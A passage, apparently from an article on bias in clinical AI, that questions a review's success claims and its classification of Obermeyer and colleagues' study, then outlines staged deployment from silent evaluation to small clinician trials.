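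About 86% of the studies reported success, but each defined success in its own way. None reported asking patients or other affected people how large a reduction in bias would matter. Studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. The review's classification is also questionable, because it lists Obermeyer and colleagues' work as showing no observable effect, although predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

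Gadhoumi and colleagues describe how to introduce a system into patient care in stages. In a silent evaluation, the system runs on current cases but clinicians don't see its output. A hospital could use this stage to check how often a rewritten query contains an invented fact, or how often a vote overrides a difference that a patient needs. A small trial could then show the output to some clinicians and compare their decisions with usual care.
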